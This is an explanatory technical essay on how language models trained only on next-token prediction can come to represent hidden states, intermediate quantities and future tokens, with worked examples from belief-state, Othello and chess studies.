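# Why a model trained only to predict the next token can acquire planning and intermediate computation

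## What next-token training asks for and what a transformer can do

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Developers train large models in several stages. The first stage, pretraining, trains the network only to give high probability to the actual next token at each point in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and to favour some kinds of answer over others.

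Researchers have found that networks trained to predict the next token do more than store which word tends to follow which. Some compute a quantity on the way to an answer without ever writing it out. Some keep track of a situation that the text only implies, such as the position of the pieces on a game board. A few represent a word several tokens before it appears, and that representation changes the words in between. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that the error at each step depends only on the prediction at that step, so it is not obvious why training would produce any preparation for later steps.

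### One token's score and a whole text's score

The score is less short-sighted than it looks. For a text of three tokens, the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3)=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\,P(x_3\mid x_1,x_2),$$

and the pattern continues for any length. This is an identity, with no approximation in it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, draw the consequence that for any distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. That includes chess games, proofs and detective novels, whose authors certainly thought ahead. But it is an existence result, and it leaves open whether training will find the predictor.

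A network computes its probabilities by giving every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and applying the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a four-word vocabulary, where the text so far is "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that".

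Now take the three-token text "The dog barked", and suppose that a model gives these probabilities:

| Token | Text before it | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (nothing) | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| dog | The | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| barked | The dog | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.0005, the model's probability for the whole text. The three losses add up to 7.60, which is $-\ln 0.0005$, so the sum of the one-token losses is the loss on the whole text. If a better model doubles the last probability to 0.5, the total loss falls by 0.69. Doubling the probability of any other token would reduce the loss by the same amount, even if predicting that token correctly depended on a remark three pages earlier.

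Averaged over enough text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If "barked" follows "The dog" in a quarter of all cases, the best probability a model can give it is 0.25. A higher probability would reduce the loss in those cases but increase it by more, in total, in the other three quarters.

### True tokens in training, the model's own tokens in use

In the table, the condition for "barked" is "The dog", although the model gave "dog" only one chance in fifty. Even if it gave "man" ten times that probability, the input to the next row would still be "dog", because that is the word in the text. This is called teacher forcing. In training, the model always receives the true earlier tokens and never its own guesses. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that teacher forcing follows from the chain rule and the aim of making the training text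 as probable as possible, so nobody had to add it as a special trick.

During generation, the network produces its probabilities, and a separate procedure picks one token and adds it to the input for the next run. The procedure may always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding and tends to give generic, repetitive text. Or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "all" would come up 44 times in a hundred. Either way, the model continues from its own output. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) calls training a comfort zone by comparison, because the next input comes from the real text however wrong the last prediction was.

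A common criticism of next-token predictors is that their errors compound. With a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86%. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this arithmetic but object to what critics conclude from it, because a predictor that is 99% accurate at every step may have learned a good plan and then failed to carry it out. A separate problem is that teacher forcing does not produce an accurate predictor for certain planning tasks.

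Teacher forcing also determines what pretraining can reward. Gradient descent, the training procedure, calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. A later loss can therefore adjust an earlier computation only if that computation affected the loss. The model's choice of words can't affect later losses, because pretraining samples no tokens and the later text is already fixed.

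Pretraining never rewards a model for writing text that is easier to continue, a property that the essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls consequence-blindness. Suppose that "barked" and "ran" each follow "The dog" in a quarter of cases, and that sentences with "barked" continue more predictably. If a model favours "barked" by moving the two probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.4 and 0.1, its average loss at this position rises by about 0.11. Its loss at later positions doesn't change, because the training text still contains "ran" just as often.

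The essay notes that its argument weakens once the training data include text written by models, because the data are then no longer independent of the model's behaviour. A reader commenting on the essay adds that in reinforcement learning on written reasoning, the model's own tokens do return as input and the reward depends on the outcome they lead to. Even when training gives no incentive for a habit, a network could still acquire it.

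Consequence-blindness is different from indifference to later tokens, which pretraining does not produce. The model's output has no influence on the later text, but its internal states at one position influence its own predictions at later positions. Gradients flow back through those states, so training can favour pre-caching, which means computing something at one position because it lowers the loss at later ones. Pre-caching depends on how the network connects one position to another.

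### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the standard design. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of $d$ numbers called its embedding, combined with information about its position in the text. In the original transformer of 2017, $d$ was 512. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two main components, attention and a feedforward network. Neither component replaces the vector. Each takes a rescaled copy of it, computes something, and adds the result back:

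$$o = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad h = o + \text{Feedforward}(\text{Norm}(o)).$$

The running total at a position is its residual stream, a view of the architecture that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The stream mostly represents the current token in early layers and usually represents the next token by the last layer. A final matrix, the unembedding, then turns it into logits.

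Attention is the only component that takes in anything from other positions. At each position $i$ the network computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of all positions up to and including its own, and uses the results as weights in a sum of values:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,$$

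where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The condition $j\le i$ is the causal mask. Without it the exercise would be pointless, as the network could simply copy the next token from the input. A layer has several such attention heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and a last matrix fits their combined output to the stream.

After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. An attention head at "cabinet" whose query matches the key vectors of grammatical subjects could fetch the information "plural" from the position of "keys" and add it to the residual stream at "cabinet". Later components could then raise the logit of "are". The architecture permits this, but finding out whether a given model does it this way takes experiments.

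The feedforward network is a small two-layer network that processes each position separately. Its hidden layer is wider than the stream (2,048 numbers against 512 in the original design). Its weights differ from layer to layer, but each layer uses the same feedforward weights and attention matrices at every position. A computation learned at one position will therefore also run at other positions where the incoming vector is similar, even if it isn't useful there.

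A transformer's depth is also fixed. The smallest GPT-3 model had 12 layers and the largest had 96, and each token passes once through every layer of the model, whether it is a comma or the answer to a multiplication. A calculation whose steps depend on one another has to fit within those layers, unless the model writes some of the steps as tokens, which then go back into the first layer as input.

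This limit is softened because later positions can use work done at earlier ones. The causal mask prevents a new token from changing the states before it, so software that generates text can store their keys and values instead of recomputing them. A later position can use anything an earlier one has put into its stream, including results that had no bearing on the token written there. However, each layer can use only what earlier positions held after the previous layer, so a result that an earlier position first reaches in layer 30 is unavailable to later positions until layer 31.

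A transformer can therefore pass information from earlier to later positions in a text through two channels. One is the visible tokens, each a single item from the vocabulary. The other is the vectors computed at every layer, which can carry more information but do not appear in the output.

### Look-ahead, intermediate variables and latent planning

An intermediate variable is a quantity that a model computes and uses to make a prediction but doesn't write out. For example, a text might say that a woman buys three pens at £2 each and a notebook for £4, and then continue "In total she paid £". A model that predicts 10 by first computing 6, the total for the pens, has used 6 as an intermediate variable. The 6 helps the model predict the very next token but carries no information about what comes after the 10.

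Look-ahead means that a model's state carries information about tokens beyond the next one, whether or not the model uses it. After "Once upon", the next token is almost certainly "a", but the model's state very probably also carries information about "time". This takes little extra computation, because whatever marks the phrase as the opening of a fairy tale can be used to predict both words.

Being able to read future tokens from a model's internal states doesn't show that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Many future tokens would be readable from its states, yet the task requires no plan. They use the term latent planning only for an internal representation of a future token or concept that meets two conditions. It must cause the model to produce that token at least two places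 further on (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to produce a context into which the token fits (backward planning).

Their everyday example is the sentence opening "Someone who handles financial records is", which continues "an accountant". The word "an" is right only because of the noun that follows. If a representation of "accountant" is already active and makes the model favor "an" over "a", the forward and backward conditions both hold. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may well form at "Texas" and later cause "Austin". That meets the forward condition but not the backward one, because "is" would have come next for any state and any capital.

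Other researchers define planning slightly differently. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use the same two terms for two stages of one process, forming a representation of the goal and using it to produce the tokens in between. They count planning as successful only if those tokens make the goal more likely. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires a single component of the internal state to have an output direction that favours the future token, and requires that subtracting the component affect that token when the model writes the passage again. The strict two-part definition is more useful here because it does not count text as planned just because it is predictable. However, all of these definitions include a causal claim, which researchers cannot establish just by looking at an internal state.

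### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually look for information inside a model with a probe, which is a second, simpler model, often a linear one. They run the original model over thousands of texts, save the residual stream at one chosen layer and position, and label each saved vector with the quantity of interest, such as the tense of the sentence or the token three places ahead. They then train the probe to predict the label from the vector and test it on new texts. If it predicts well, the information was in the vector.

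Even that modest conclusion needs care, since a probe can learn to compute the answer itself. Wu and colleagues ruled this out in an artificial task by training a linear probe to recover $\sin(10x)$, where $x$ was the model's input. The correlation between $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ is below $10^{-20}$, so a linear probe could not have produced the sine from the input, and the transformer must have computed it. Such guarantees are rare in ordinary text. Neighbouring words are correlated, so a probe for a future token should at least be compared with a prediction from the visible words alone.

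A vector can contain information that no later component uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports an example from rhyming couplets. At the break between the two lines, the internal states of many models contain information suited to planning the coming rhyme. But throughout the second line, all the Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters and all the Llama 3 models up to 70 billion rely instead on the last word of the first line. Someone using only a probe would have wrongly located the plan at the line break.

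To test whether a model uses part of its internal state, researchers change that part and watch the output. The simplest change is ablation, which sets the part to zero. If an "accountant" component drives the prediction of "an", ablating it should make "an" less probable. Hanna and Ameisen ablated the component on sentences the model completed correctly and multiplied it by five on sentences it got wrong. They did the same to randomly chosen components as a control, because any damage can spoil a prediction. Ablating random components occasionally hurt predictions, but amplifying them did not help.

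Patching replaces a state in one run of a model with a state from another run. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of Texas is" and "The capital of France is", then copies the vector at "France" in some layer to the position of "Texas" in the first run and lets that run continue. If the answer changes to "Paris", the vector carried the information that determines the answer. Researchers can repeat this for each layer and position to map where the information is at each stage.

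In steering, the researcher adds a vector instead. Maar and colleagues build theirs from two sets of prompts, such as questions that suggest one answer and questions that suggest another. They average the model's state over each set at the same layer and position, then subtract one average from the other. They multiply the difference by 1.5 and add the result to the residual stream at a single token.

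Interventions can also mislead. A large enough push can put a network into a state that no real text would produce, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. If deleting a component has no effect, the component may still matter, because another may carry the same information. The conclusion also depends on which tokens the researcher examines. Maar and colleagues pair nouns that take different articles, such as "heart" and "eye", and steer the model at the question mark, before it starts its answer. If the noun changes, that is evidence of forward planning. Evidence of backward planning requires the article to change too, because if the model wrote "a eye", steering would have changed its goal but not the word leading up to it.

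## Why accurate prediction requires tracking hidden variables

A model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the real frequencies. We can show this with a short identity, and use the same identity to work out which differences between earlier texts a perfect predictor has to preserve.

### What the lowest possible loss requires

Let $c$ be a context, meaning all the text before some position. Let $p(x\mid c)$ be the real frequency with which the token $x$ follows it, and $q(x\mid c)$ the probability that the model gives to $x$. The average loss in that context is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

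$$-\sum_x p(x\mid c)\ln q(x\mid c)\;=\;-\sum_x p(x\mid c)\ln p(x\mid c)\;+\;\sum_x p(x\mid c)\ln\frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}.$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is. No model can reduce it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) of the model from the true distribution. Because $\ln y\le y-1$ for every positive $y$, this sum is never negative, and it is zero only if $q$ equals $p$ for every token. When the model in the earlier example favoured "barked" over "ran", the 0.11 increase in its average loss was entirely KL divergence.

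The average loss over all positions reaches its minimum only if the model's predictions match the real next-token frequencies in every context that occurs. If two contexts have different frequencies and the model makes the same prediction for both, at least one prediction is wrong and the loss is above the minimum. The same requirement applies to later tokens, because each context becomes part of longer ones. Two texts may allow the same next word but require different words ten tokens later, and a perfect predictor must still be able to tell them apart at that point.

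In "She drinks either tea or coffee" and "She drinks neither tea nor coffee", the words "either" and "neither" allow much the same next words, so confusing them adds little loss when predicting "tea" but more when predicting the conjunction. If the two sentences are equally common and the conjunction always follows "tea", a predictor that still has the distinction can give the right conjunction a probability of 1, for a loss of zero. A predictor that has lost it can do no better than 0.5 for each conjunction, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Favoring one conjunction raises the average loss, which is 1.20 nats with probabilities of 0.9 for "or" and 0.1 for "nor".

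A transformer does not have to carry the distinction forward from word to word. In "neither the tea that her sister brought back from Assam nor", an attention head at "Assam" can attend directly to "neither", so the positions in between need not store anything about it. A recurrent network does have to carry the distinction forward, because it processes the text one token at a time and compresses everything so far into a single state.

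In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) draw on a theorem from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of optimal prediction. The theorem implies that a recurrent network with the lowest possible loss must hold, in its current state, everything about the past that helps to predict any part of the future. They say the implication for transformers is much less obvious, and hypothesize that a transformer holds the same information somewhere in its layers at each position. A transformer with the lowest possible loss only has to work out the relevant facts by the time it needs them for a prediction. It can do this for "neither" by looking back at one word, but to work out other hidden variables it has to combine information from many earlier words.

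### Belief states

The standard mathematical setting for such variables is the hidden Markov model, a process with a fixed set of hidden states. At each step, the process emits a token and moves to a new state, both with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens. The observer's belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign to the hidden states, given the tokens so far. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally, without reference to hidden states, as any summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full past does.

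Shai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a 0 or a 1 chosen at random. The process has three hidden states. $S_0$ always emits 0 and moves to $S_1$, which always emits 1 and moves to $S_R$. $S_R$ emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to $S_0$. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3.

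Suppose the first token is 1. $S_0$ never emits a 1, so it drops out as the starting state. $S_1$ always does, which contributes 1/3, and the process would now be in $S_R$. $S_R$ does so half the time, which contributes 1/6, and the process would now be in $S_0$. The two contributions add up to 1/2, the probability of seeing a 1 at all. Dividing each by this total gives a new belief of 2/3 for $S_R$ and 1/3 for $S_0$. In general, if $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix whose entries are the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, the update is

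$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total. Applying the rule to a few short texts gives:

| Tokens seen | Belief in $S_0$ | Belief in $S_1$ | Belief in $S_R$ | Probability that 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
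| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After both 10 and 01, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so next-token probabilities alone don't distinguish the two. But if that token is 0, the one after it is certain to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The two texts are equally common, so a predictor that had merged them would incur a loss of $\ln 2$ at this point, the same as if it had lost track of "neither".

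The table also shows that a predictor has to learn both the process, here the repeating pattern, and how to work out from the tokens where in the pattern the process currently is. Working out the position can be much harder to learn than the pattern itself. In the example, a few tokens are usually enough to identify the position, but some processes with only three hidden states produce infinitely many belief states. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that in ordinary text the decisive evidence may also lie arbitrarily far back.

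### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether training produces such beliefs. They trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models, where they could calculate the correct belief for every input. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs reachable in Mess3 form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the model's final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal.

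A flexible enough fit can find patterns in noise, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually over training and also appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

The fractal, the best-known picture from this work, is weak evidence that the model represents more than it needs to predict the next token. In Mess3, the belief can be calculated exactly from the next-token probabilities with a linear formula, so a model that represented only those probabilities could have produced the same picture.

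The second process gives better evidence. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match (their exclusive-or). It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these states. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation ($R^2=0.95$), while distances between next-token probabilities explained only 31%. So the transformer distinguished between pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones.

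Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs only by combining the residual streams of all the layers. This is consistent with the task, because the last layer only has to produce the next token's probabilities and can discard any distinction that doesn't affect them. The task also doesn't require the model to store beliefs in a form that a linear map can read, since a hand-built transformer solves the exclusive-or process perfectly without doing so. Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the representations, so their results show that the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

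The models had been trained only on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same structure in ordinary language models. They gave six open models, with between two and nine billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these for the study, so the language models had probably not seen them in training and had to learn the pattern from the prompt. In Qwen3.5-9B, the model they report in most detail, predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From then on, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the model.

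Some of that accuracy does not depend on longer-range structure in the sequences. When Balcells and colleagues fed the models sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before it, probes still recovered a good part of what the full process would have implied. For most processes, the probes scored higher on the real sequences, by roughly the amount the theory predicted.

Balcells and colleagues also shifted the part of the residual stream that encoded the belief towards a different belief, in the last ten positions of the prompt. The model's prediction moved to what the new belief implied, whereas injecting a random belief had no such effect. This is evidence that the model uses the encoded belief, but every belief contains the next-token probabilities, and those probabilities alone might explain the effect. They leave open whether the rest of the belief influences anything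 beyond the current prediction.

Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models predict almost, but not quite, optimally. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a calculation based on the last three to five letters, although its internal states contained enough information to do better.

### Board positions in game transcripts

The hidden variable in a list of board game moves is the position on the board. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript records only the square of each new disc. The colour of any disc at move 40 depends on everything that has happened along its row, column and diagonals, so a model can't find it by looking back at any single earlier token.

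In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million transcripts of random legal Othello games. They represented each move as one of 60 unrelated tokens and gave the model no information about the board or the rules. After training, its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another model on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. When tested on games with that opening, this model's most probable next move was illegal in 0.02% of positions.

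They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal states. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. The result on the untrained network shows how much a probe of this kind can compute by itself.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues changed the model's internal state until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 if the model had ignored the change. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), where the model can't have been recalling similar games.

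The linear probes had failed because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for linear probes that used black, white and empty. The player to move changes every turn, so the direction in the residual stream that means "black" on one move means "white" on the next, and a linear probe for a fixed colour cannot follow the change. The relative labels also suit the task, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues could then change the model's representation of a disc's colour by adding a vector to the residual stream, which worked as well as the earlier method.

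Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model may not always work out the whole board first. They suggest that simpler rules suffice late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Altering the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these positions, so the model seems to have more than one way to reach an answer. Probe accuracy is also weak evidence of how elaborate the computation is, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read the board even in an Othello model with a single layer.

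In random games, the position is the only hidden variable, but games between people also depend on the players' skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model to predict the next character in transcripts of real chess games. Inside the model he found an estimate of the players' skill and a representation of the board, which he edited to check that the model used it. Skill helps with prediction because weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position. When he added a vector for high skill to the model's internal state, its win rate rose by a factor of up to 2.6. The model could play better than it usually did, but it had learned to match the skill of the players in each game. An author's goal can be a hidden variable in the same way.

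### Where the representations break down

A model can predict well on familiar text without tracking the whole state correctly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests for this by looking beyond the next token. If two different sequences lead to the same state, a model that tracks the state should accept exactly the same continuations after both. The paper applies the test to transformers trained on taxi routes, where the state is the taxi's location. A model trained on random routes scored 100% when the test compared only single next steps, but 50% when it compared longer continuations.

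The same paper tests two Othello models from Li and colleagues, the one trained on random games and another on about 110,000 championship games. As each model played out a game, the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The model trained on random games continued almost perfectly, but the championship model failed immediately. Yet on ordinary championship games, only about 5% of the championship model's top-ranked moves had been illegal, and a nonlinear probe could read over 90% of the squares from its internal states.

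The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the championship model was trained on less than one per cent as many games as the other model, and those games were also less varied. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so positions that follow from unusual moves are rare in their transcripts. The entropy argument allows for this result whichever the cause, because it constrains the model only in contexts that occur in the text, and in proportion to how often they occur.

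Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, summarise this paper and a 2025 study by the same lead author, Vafa, as finding that the Othello model's representation is especially fragile for different boards with the same legal next moves, the Othello equivalent of 10 and 01 in the table. Rofin and colleagues trained their own model on random games and compared the squares that affected the current legal moves with those that didn't. Linear probes read the irrelevant squares less accurately, though still better than chance, and the difference between the two kinds of square grew in the deeper layers. Rofin and colleagues attribute this difference to the training signal, because errors on the very next move improve the representation of only the relevant squares. A perfect predictor would need to track both kinds,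 since a disc that doesn't affect the legal moves now may affect them later.

### The detective novel

The most quoted informal version of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in a public conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang in March 2023. He imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to name the criminal, and the text stops just before the name. Sutskever argued that a network has to understand the story to predict the next word well, and that the better it predicts such words, the more it understands. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports the general claim behind the example, that a network trained to predict the next word learns a representation of the process that produced the text.

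The entropy argument supports part of this. If the clues settle who committed the crime, the true probability of the culprit's name, given the whole book, is close to 1. With six suspects, a predictor that can't tell them apart incurs a loss of $\ln 6$, or about 1.79 nats, at the name. To reach the lowest possible loss, a model must therefore predict the right name even in novels it has never seen, where it would have to infer the answer from the clues.

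But 1.79 nats is very little compared with the loss on a whole novel. Spread over 100,000 tokens, it is 0.000018 nats per token. A model could reduce its loss by the same amount by raising its probability for every token in the book by about 0.002%, which slightly better guesses about punctuation might achieve. It may also achieve much of the 1.79-nat reduction without solving the case. The culprit is seldom the first person the police arrest, and for a famous book, plot summaries elsewhere in the training data may include the name. If such hints raise the probability of the right name to one half, solving the case can reduce the loss by only another 0.69 nats.

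A model's finite size also limits what it can represent. Shai and colleagues argue that a model with minimal loss probably needs a residual stream with at least as many dimensions as there are states in the simplest process that could generate the text. For board games and natural language, that number would exceed the size of any residual stream, so they expect real models to compress their belief states. What information this compression loses is an open question. The model also has to complete the deduction within a fixed number of layers, unless it can write out some of the steps.

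Sutskever's stronger claim, that understanding grows with every improvement in prediction, does not follow from the entropy argument. A lower loss means a smaller divergence on average, and the average doesn't show in which contexts the model improved. The taxi model is a small counterexample to simply equating prediction with understanding, since it predicted single next steps perfectly but still failed to recognize when it was in the same location. Researchers have to test case by case whether a better predictor has learned to follow clues or only to spell the suspects' names more reliably.

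When Huang asked whether predicting the next word could teach reasoning, Sutskever replied that the network's reasoning was not yet as good as its other capabilities. He said that asking the network to think out loud helped a great deal, and that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go.

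## Predicting text whose author was working towards a goal

The author of a detective novel usually knows who the culprit is before writing the first chapter, and chooses the clues and false leads to suit that ending. On a smaller scale, someone who writes "an" before "accountant" has already chosen the noun. In both cases the words depend on a goal the reader can't see yet, so predicting the next word well means working out which goals would explain the words so far.

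### A sum over possible goals

Statistical models of text often divide writing into stages. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) models a document by drawing a hidden context and then drawing words that suit it. If the context is "friends in a bar", words like "beer" and "wine" become more probable. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) adds a step in between, where the situation influences what a speaker means and both influence the words. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts earlier, with an author whose beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something. The training data contain only the resulting text, so a language model has to learn the text's distribution without seeing the intentions.

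Let $c$ be the text so far, $g$ a possible goal and $x$ the next token. If the goals exclude one another and cover every case, then

$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_g P(g\mid c)\,P(x\mid c,g).$$

The probability of the next word is a sum over the author's possible goals. Each term is the probability of a goal $g$ given the text so far $c$, written $P(g\mid c)$, multiplied by the probability of the next word if that were the goal. The probabilities $P(g\mid c)$ work like a belief state, with goals in place of hidden states.

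Take "Someone who handles financial records is", the sentence from Hanna and Ameisen, and suppose that writers who begin this way intend "accountant" with probability 0.6, "bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "auditor" with 0.1. These odds are invented. If the next word is always an article, "an" has a probability of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Once the article is visible, the odds change:

| Intended noun | Before the article | After "an" | After "a" |
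|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0 |
| bookkeeper | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| auditor | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0 |

English uses "a" far more often than "an", so a predictor that relies only on word frequency might give "an" a probability of only 0.2. Its loss is 1.61 nats in the 70% of cases where "an" follows and 0.22 in the rest, or 1.19 on average. A predictor that first infers which noun is likely to follow, and so gives "an" a probability of 0.7, has an average loss of 0.61. No predictor can average less than that, because the writer's choice of noun can't yet be determined from the text.

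The formula gives the right probability, but a network could arrive at it in more than one way. It could memorise that "an" usually follows this sentence, but that wouldn't help with a description it had never seen. Inferring the noun would help there, and would also reduce the loss one token later, at the noun itself. Both are reasons for training to favour a representation of the probable nouns.

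The reason is weaker for distant goals, such as the ending of a detective novel. Knowing the culprit helps to predict a planted clue but hardly helps to predict the word after "out of the".

### Inferring an author from the text

Andreas used an artificial encyclopedia to test whether a network learns to infer what kind of author wrote a text. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, but does not include the author's type. Andreas trained a recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles.

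That is probably close to the best possible score. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, one in sixteen authors who believe everything would draw all five propositions from the same set by chance. Even an ideal reader would misjudge those authors, and so would be right about 98% of the time. Andreas also started the network from its average state for articles by the first type of author. The network then produced articles consistent with that type 89% of the time, which is evidence that it uses the information.

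His example from real text is an experiment published in 2017 by Radford and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units, by itself, predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative. Holding that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

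These experiments show that networks can infer something about the author, such as their attitude or beliefs, and write accordingly. Attitudes and beliefs influence a text from the first word, but a culprit's name or a rhyme comes later, and the earlier words have to lead up to it. The experiments don't show a network representing such an ending and choosing words to reach it.

### How a sampled word commits a model to a goal

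When a model generates the sentence about financial records, the noun is not yet chosen when the sampling procedure draws the article. The network gives "an" a probability of 0.7. If the procedure draws "an", that word becomes part of the input, and the network treats it like any other word in a text, as evidence of what the writer meant. The probability of "accountant" rises from 0.6 to 0.86, and that of "bookkeeper" falls to zero. If the procedure draws "a" instead, "bookkeeper" becomes certain.

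A human writer picks the noun and then the article that goes with it, whereas sampling picks the article first, which narrows down the nouns. If the predictor is perfect, the results are still the same: over many runs it writes "accountant" 60% of the time, "bookkeeper" 30% and "auditor" 10%, exactly as the human writers do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that drawing an action from probabilities summed over a hidden variable is equivalent to drawing the hidden variable first and then acting on it. The encyclopedia network behaved roughly like this. It began each article without an author, yet 31% of its articles fitted the first type, 33% the second and 36% only the authors who believe everything.

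Greedy decoding breaks the equivalence. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for "accountant", 0.35 for "bookkeeper" and 0.25 for "cashier". "Accountant" is the most probable noun, but "a" has a probability of 0.6 because it precedes both of the other nouns, so greedy decoding writes "a bookkeeper".

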